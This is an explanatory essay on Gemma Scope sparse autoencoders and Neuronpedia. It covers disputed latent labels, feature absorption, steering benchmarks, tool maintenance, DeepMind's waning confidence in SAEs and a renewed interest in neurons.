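Readers can't just trust the label for latent 2450 in a layer-24 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, because Neuronpedia lists three that differ. GPT-4o mini produced "references to grants, funding, or financial support in research contexts", Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "Code snippets and programming elements", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the list "grant, alter, Farr, infty" instead of a description.

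The example texts would normally settle this, but the page has displayed "No Known Activations" in their place. The latent does fire, since the same page gives its frequency as 0.167% of tokens, or roughly 7,900 tokens in Decode's sample. The examples may have failed to load.

The page still lists the words the latent promotes. Five of the top ten look like names from computer code: BorderRadius, contextLoads, CreateTagHelper, RetentionPolicy and ConstraintMaker. Most of the others are fragments of German, Arabic and Spanish. None has anything to do with funding, but the words a latent promotes need not resemble the words that activate it. Only one layer of Gemma comes after this latent, so the list should be a better guide to its effect than such a list would be at layer 6. However, the highest score is 0.69 and the lowest is −0.54, for the fragment "EDES", so no word stands out much.

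This may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4o mini worked from passages and activation strengths. The method behind the two Gemini labels is called "np_acts-logits-general", which suggests that those models saw the promoted words as well, and the code label could have come mainly from them. "Grant" appears in labels from both methods, so the latent probably does fire on that word. Whether money has to be involved is another matter, and a few test sentences would help to find out:

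| Test text | If "funding" is right | If "code" is right | If the fragments are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The foundation paid for the lab's research." | fires | silent | silent |
| "The king will grant your wish." | silent | silent | fires on "grant" |
| A line of Python that sorts a list | silent | fires | silent |
| "They had to alter the curtains." | silent | silent | fires on "alter" |

The code and fragment labels could both be partly right. "Grant" and "alter" are commands in SQL, a language for databases, and "infty" is how the typesetting language LaTeX writes the infinity sign. If the latent fires on "grant" in a database command but not in the sentence about the king, that supports the code label. A code latent would also not be unusual, since many of the 16,384 Gemma Scope latents that Google PAIR mapped by their labels concerned programming.

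Judging from the page alone, the funding label looks like the weakest of the three, since a labelling model could easily produce a label about research grants from a few uses of "grant". It's also possible that the latent has no single clear meaning and all three labels are wrong.

### Latents that skip words

The S-latent from earlier never fires on "short", and its dashboard doesn't show this gap. Chanin and colleagues, supervised by Bloom, found many gaps like this and named the cause feature absorption.

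They chose first letters because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property from the activations. They then found the SAE latent that best matched each probe, and did this for more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs. No SAE did as well as the probes. Latent 6510 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 out of 1.

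On "short", a different latent fires, number 1085, which responds to variants of that word. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" probe as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much S as latent 6510 would. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced Gemma's preference for the answer S, but had no significant effect when the team first removed the S part from the latent's direction. Gemma therefore did represent the first letter of "short", but the SAE captured it in latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

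Training favors this. Suppose the activations for "short" are s + h, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and h covers everything else about the word. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both to be active, which adds 2λ to the loss from the previous section. If the "short" latent instead has the direction s + h, it can reconstruct the activations alone. The error is the same, and the penalty falls to λ as long as the "starts with S" latent does not activate.

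Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for the older penalty on the sum of latent values. If a share p of tokens has both features and a share q has only the general one, full absorption cuts the average penalty from 2p + q to p + q. They also trained a tiny SAE on four invented features, and it recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the general feature's latent stayed off whenever the specific feature's latent fired.

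Changing the SAE's size or sparsity helps only partly. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but less sparse ones produced more false positives. In the second half of the model, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 50 to 100, a range that includes the demo's SAE, though the best setting varied by letter. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the team counted a case only if the main latent was completely inactive and one other latent clearly took its place. Their test also stopped working after layer 17, because by then Gemma had moved the spelling information to a later token.

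In the forum discussion of *A is for Absorption*, one commenter worried that spelling was too unusual a task to be representative. The reply was that absorption should occur wherever a general feature regularly accompanies a specific one, as "noun" does with "dogs", but that someone would have to test this. Bloom stressed that the finding was "about how SAEs obscure how models work", not about how models work. This is a fair defence of Gemma, and of the idea that it has features to find, but it is less reassuring for people using the browser, who see the model only through the SAE.

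Researchers have been working on ways to reduce absorption in new SAEs, but the SAEs from 2024 remain unchanged. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute absorption to SAEs assigning latents inconsistently across samples, and add a training term to discourage it. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page also lists Matryoshka SAEs that Chanin released in April 2025, which use nested dictionaries meant to keep general latents intact.

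When an expected latent doesn't fire, the concept may still be present, and a user can look at which latents fire instead. A probe is safer if there are enough labelled examples. For a concept like deception there may be no reliable labels, so it would be hard to tell which cases a "deception" latent had missed.

### Good label scores on untrained models

Researchers often score automatic labels with a prediction test like the one in Neuronpedia's old game. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score means an SAE has found something the model learned.

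They used Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on these models and on untrained copies with random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge whether the marks fitted the label.

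In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in small models. This lends some support to the worry from 2024 that SAEs might mostly pick up patterns in the text. But the latents differed, as in the Anthropic test that Bloom had cited in reply. Latents from random models tended to fire on one token or a few, even in late layers, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to label, so it scores well even if the model has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

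So the result doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real. Heap and colleagues wrote that some latents clearly come from learned computation, and they recommended keeping the scores as "useful but insufficient" evidence. They also didn't test Gemma.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of the 2B model. Over five runs with different random seeds, the average label score was 0.839 and varied by only about 0.004, so the score is repeatable. But Chanin couldn't check whether it tracks SAE quality, because his artificial test model, whose true features he knew, had no natural language to label.

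If a plain word search would find the same passages that a dashboard shows, the label may be accurate but reveal little about what the model has learned. The idiom latent in DeepMind's launch post is more interesting because "Croesus", "socks" and "nail" have no spelling or topic in common.

### Steering against prompting

Steering is the most entertaining part of the demo, but it has done badly as a way to control a model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with simpler methods on Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

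Prompting, which meant telling the model to include the concept, scored 0.894 averaged over the 2B and 9B models, while SAE latents scored 0.165. Wu and colleagues had picked the latents by their Neuronpedia labels, so defenders could reply that the low score may have come from poor selection rather than from the latents themselves.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that a latent can track the model's input without having much effect on its output. One latent at layer 8 fired strongly on "primary", but when it was used for strong steering, the model just repeated "school". Another, at layer 22, promoted words for hair. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength the model repeated "hair". Latents that track the input were common in early layers, and latents that affect the output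 were common in late ones.

To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues turned up each latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured whether its promoted words became likelier. They then dropped latents with a weak effect. These are the scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where LoRA is a cheap form of finetuning and "difference of means" steers with the average difference between texts with and without the concept:

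| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe. It raised the result by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their unfiltered scores. The filter works by discarding latents, so it is little help to someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose only latent has been discarded.

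Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and matched each latent to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several of the sites, the results were about as good as LoRA's, though still behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting is a little unfair, since the model was trained to follow instructions, but they call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They think it is useful for research because if steering with the "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence that the label is right.

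It seems right to steer the same way on Neuronpedia, trying several strengths for each latent and preferring later layers. Adding more latents doesn't reliably help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that performance levelled off or fell as researchers added more of the top-ranked ones. The list of similar latents on each page may also help, because *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that how closely other directions crowd around a latent partly predicts how much steering it needs. This held in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, though less well in deep layers. For someone who mainly wants Gemma to talk about baseball, a prompt is a better choice than steering.

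## What the release did for open interpretability tools

Good research infrastructure lets researchers start work with fewer resources, gives different groups a common format, and supports uses its builders didn't plan. It also needs maintenance and should stay useful when methods change. Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia have done well at reducing the resources researchers need and at enabling reuse. But their upkeep has depended on a handful of people, and many researchers, including the DeepMind team that trained Gemma Scope's SAEs, have lost confidence in SAEs.

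### Research without training the autoencoders

Chopra (2026), an independent researcher, used existing SAEs rather than training new ones for *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. The paper studies how fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, changes the inside of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model on one task each and compared them with the original on the same test examples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. After training on logical inference, the activations at layer 22 still had a similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the similarity of the latents had fallen to 0.557.

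The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's follow-up for the Gemma 3 models, and the labels for the most disrupted latents came from Neuronpedia's API. Training and labeling all nine SAEs, the widest with 262,144 latents, would be a lot of work for one person. But faults in ready-made tools carry over to the research that uses them. A language model sorted the disrupted latents into categories such as "safety" and "code" by reading their labels, so bad labels could distort the results. A small change in the activations can also push a latent across its threshold, so the drop to 0.557 may overstate how much fine-tuning changed.

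Researchers reused the first suite in the same way. The absorption study in the previous section tested more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs to answer a question about spelling. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the first suite also enabled research on hallucination and on finding secret knowledge in a model.

People who want to compare SAE designs still have to train their own SAEs, because a fair comparison needs the same model, layer and training data. For *SAEBench* (2025), equal first authors Karvonen, Rager, Lin, Tigges and Bloom and their colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Neuronpedia hosts the results as interactive charts.

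Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which can be a poor guide. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store every possible list of activations as its own entry and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. SAEBench has eight measures, including reconstruction, label quality and absorption. One test edits the latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then checks whether the model still gives French as the language spoken there. Another starts with a classifier that predicts people's professions partly from their gender, and measures how well switching off a few latents removes the gender cue.

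Better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on the practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs, the nested kind that Chanin later added to Neuronpedia, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. Their lead in separating concepts also grew with size. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so even the highest-scoring SAE may be the wrong choice.

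### Open code and a common format

On 31 March 2025, Decode published Neuronpedia's code along with its public dataset of more than 4 terabytes. Lin wrote that the team had paused most major changes for two months to prepare. Until then, every collaboration had depended on Decode's engineers, which he said didn't scale well. With the code open, researchers can run a private copy of the site with their own model and SAEs, or add a new method themselves. They can also export their data for other copies to import. Lin thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented or organised to use. He expected Decode to keep doing most of the work in the near term.

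By November 2026, Neuronpedia listed more than 40 models, with SAEs or related tools from OpenAI, Alibaba, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Fudan University and others. Someone who has learned to read a Gemma Scope page can read most of the other models' pages too, and outsiders can write software that works across them. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes two examples: Melissa Wessel's page for comparing two latents side by side, and Michael J. Kenney's program that looks for recurring patterns in Neuronpedia's graphs of a model's computation.

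The common format doesn't fit every model. OpenAI had trained a small model on Python code, and both its negative and positive activations carry meaning, so Decode made a new kind of dashboard that shows both. The existing labelling methods didn't help much either, because they produced labels like "snippets of code", which are too general for a model trained only on code.

### A sequel and a small staff

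Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, again with a demo on Neuronpedia. It covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first suite covered only three layers of its largest model. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite.

As in 2024, the weights were ready before the Neuronpedia pages. Neuronpedia's newsletter of 28 January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), offered dashboards for more than 64 million latents, but said that Decode was still finishing some models and expected to be done by 14 February. A two-month delay is reasonable for a job of this size, but it shows that a big laboratory can release data much faster than a small organisation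 can make it readable.

Decode had also lost Bloom and Tigges, two of the three people DeepMind thanked in 2024. Bloom had gone to the UK AI Security Institute. In a comment on Manifund, Nanda said he was sad that Tigges, "the main one with a research background", had left, because he thought Lin's engineering needed to be paired with a researcher's work. Nanda had asked David Chanin, the absorption study's lead author, to apply for a grant, and funded the request in full.

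Manifund records the amount as $6,800, for SAELens and other Decode projects. Nanda also gave $13,000 to TransformerLens, another open interpretability library, and $200,000 to the research organisation Forethought. The $6,800 was only part of Decode's income, since Neuronpedia also lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic among its supporters. It was a small sum for a library that researchers in many places rely on. Chanin was actively developing SAELens in January 2026, so the money seems well spent.

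The arrangement also depends heavily on Nanda, since he also leads the team that made both suites. There are some signs that more people are sharing the work. In July 2026 Neuronpedia reported a surge of outside contributions to SAELens and thanked four contributors besides Chanin. Michael Hanna maintains circuit-tracer, a separate library that the site uses.

### DeepMind loses confidence in SAEs

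Easy access and good maintenance matter less if the method doesn't work well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, many of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, reported testing whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. They reasoned that SAEs should already let researchers do something new if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception.

The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of the new prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a detector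 built from a few meaningful latents should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations generalized better, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Detectors using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

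The SAE lost some of the useful information. A linear probe trained on the original Gemma Scope reconstructions instead of the real activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma has no single concept of it, though the distinction matters little to someone who needs a detector.

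SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. A latent for question marks was one of the best at separating the two kinds of prompt, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could find such flaws about as well.

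Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of their own result and similar failures that other groups had reported in probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They said their own result alone wouldn't have been enough. They thought the field was probably "over-invested" in SAEs, but still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues later found, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial setup where those features were known.

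Lin and Bloom wanted the site to help the field find out sooner if SAEs were bad. It did so to a fair extent, since the steering test by Wu and colleagues and the absorption study both used the public SAEs. DeepMind's own test is weaker evidence that openness helped, since the company could have run it without publishing anything.

DeepMind released a second, much larger suite even though its priorities had changed. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledged the change and said it still hoped the SAEs would be a useful tool for the community. Although this is a modest reason for storing 110 petabytes of data, it is consistent with the team's view that SAEs are worth keeping for some jobs.

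### The return to neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers who had turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed unreadable argued that this had been a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata called the idea a working hypothesis and noted that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

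Tigges had moved to Goodfire and did most of the work on the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. Given the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, they used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

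The sparsity figures come from one model, and the team agrees that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is a lot to read even if every neuron is clear. The test also found that Goodfire's figure had left out a sub-network that is always active. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%.

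Other work supports part of Goodfire's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE latents. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

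Their results on practical tasks are more mixed. In the second part of the work, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. So neurons have the same weakness as SAEs when labelled examples are available, but they require no extra training.

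If neurons are good enough for interpretability, nobody needs to use a laboratory's compute to train another Gemma Scope. But neurons also need dashboards and labels, and someone has to make and host them. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models on 9 November 2026, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. Lin had started with the neurons of GPT-2 small in 2023 and was now returning to neurons with far more data.

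### How much the 2024 launch explains

Neuronpedia also hosts newer methods that work differently from SAEs. Circuit tracing, which usually uses transcoders, graphs the steps inside a model that lead to an output. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic researchers, lists concepts that seem to be active inside a model. When someone asked a Qwen model how many legs the web-spinning animal has, it answered correctly without writing out any steps, and "spiders" topped the lens's list.

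Natural language autoencoders, also from Anthropic, are pairs of models in which one turns activations into ordinary text and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warned that these models can confabulate. They also gave the first model an SAE latent and sometimes got a reasonable label, though they said they had "no idea" why it worked. If this method can be made reliable, it could be used to relabel the Gemma Scope pages with little compute.

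Most of this range can't be traced to the launch of Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia's API dates from March 2024, four months before the launch, and Lin said Decode open-sourced Neuronpedia because it had limited engineering time. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders came from Anthropic's research. Working with DeepMind may have made Neuronpedia a more attractive partner for other laboratories, but there is no direct evidence of this.

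The launch had a clearer effect on Neuronpedia's size. Its collection grew roughly a hundredfold in the year to March 2025, and Gemma Scope's latents could account for more than half of it. ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, built exercises on Gemma Scope's 2024 SAEs, and DeepMind said the course would switch to the new ones.

The method and main software for circuit tracing came from Anthropic, but DeepMind recommends the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for tracing circuits in Gemma 3.

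Gemma Scope 2 is the clearest successor to the launch. DeepMind supplied the weights and Decode Research made the pages, as they had for the first release. DeepMind trained the new SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, partly to reduce the feature absorption that Chanin's team had found in the first suite.
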